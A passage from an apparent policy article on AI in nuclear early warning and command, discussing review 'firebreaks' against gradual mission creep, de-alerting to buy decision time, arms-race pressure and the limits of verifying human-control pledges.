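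The report also recommends "firebreaks" to stop a tool from being gradually moved into more sensitive work. A model might begin by sorting satellite images for analysts with plenty of time. If it does well, someone might connect it to a system that tracks mobile launchers, and a few years later its output might appear in a warning display. Each step looks small, and no one ever decides to put AI into nuclear warning. A firebreak would require a new review, new tests and fresh permission before each new use. Foreign governments couldn't verify this, but a country's own auditors could check whether the permission existed and what the model was connected to.

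### More time to decide

A promise of human control means more if the human has time to exercise it. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats a chance to talk. The usual argument for military AI, by contrast, is that it speeds up decisions.

A government could give itself more time to decide by planning to absorb an attack before retaliating, or by keeping warheads apart from missiles. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Physical measures such as separating warheads are easier to check than promises about software, because an inspector can see whether a missile has a warhead on it. They also work no matter what kind of computer produces a false warning.

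The usual objection is that missiles that can't fire quickly are easier to destroy, and that putting warheads back on them in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. This objection is reasonable for a country that depends on silos but much weaker for one with submarines at sea.

### The fear of falling behind

Su and colleagues warn that states may put more AI into their nuclear forces for fear of being left behind. Saltini and Pan expect a state that feels weaker than its rivals to accept more risk in return for faster decisions. The political climate adds to this pressure. After his September meeting with Xi, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".

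Bessent answered that a rule requiring human involvement has nothing to do with the competition over AI. He is mostly right about the launch decision itself. Skipping the president would save a few minutes, which matter little to a country whose submarines would survive an attack, and the United States can still compete in every other use of AI.

Early warning is a harder case because better detection is an advantage, and a government that refused to use AI there might learn less about an attack than its rivals would. But a government could run an AI system alongside the existing one for several years, compare their errors, and let officers keep direct access to the sensor data. It would lose little by testing slowly, since the existing system would still be working.

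States with small or vulnerable forces have more reason to worry. If a rival's AI could find their hidden missiles, a promise that the rival's president will personally approve any attack wouldn't reassure them much. They might also ask for limits on using AI to track their missiles, which would be at least as hard to verify as the promise.
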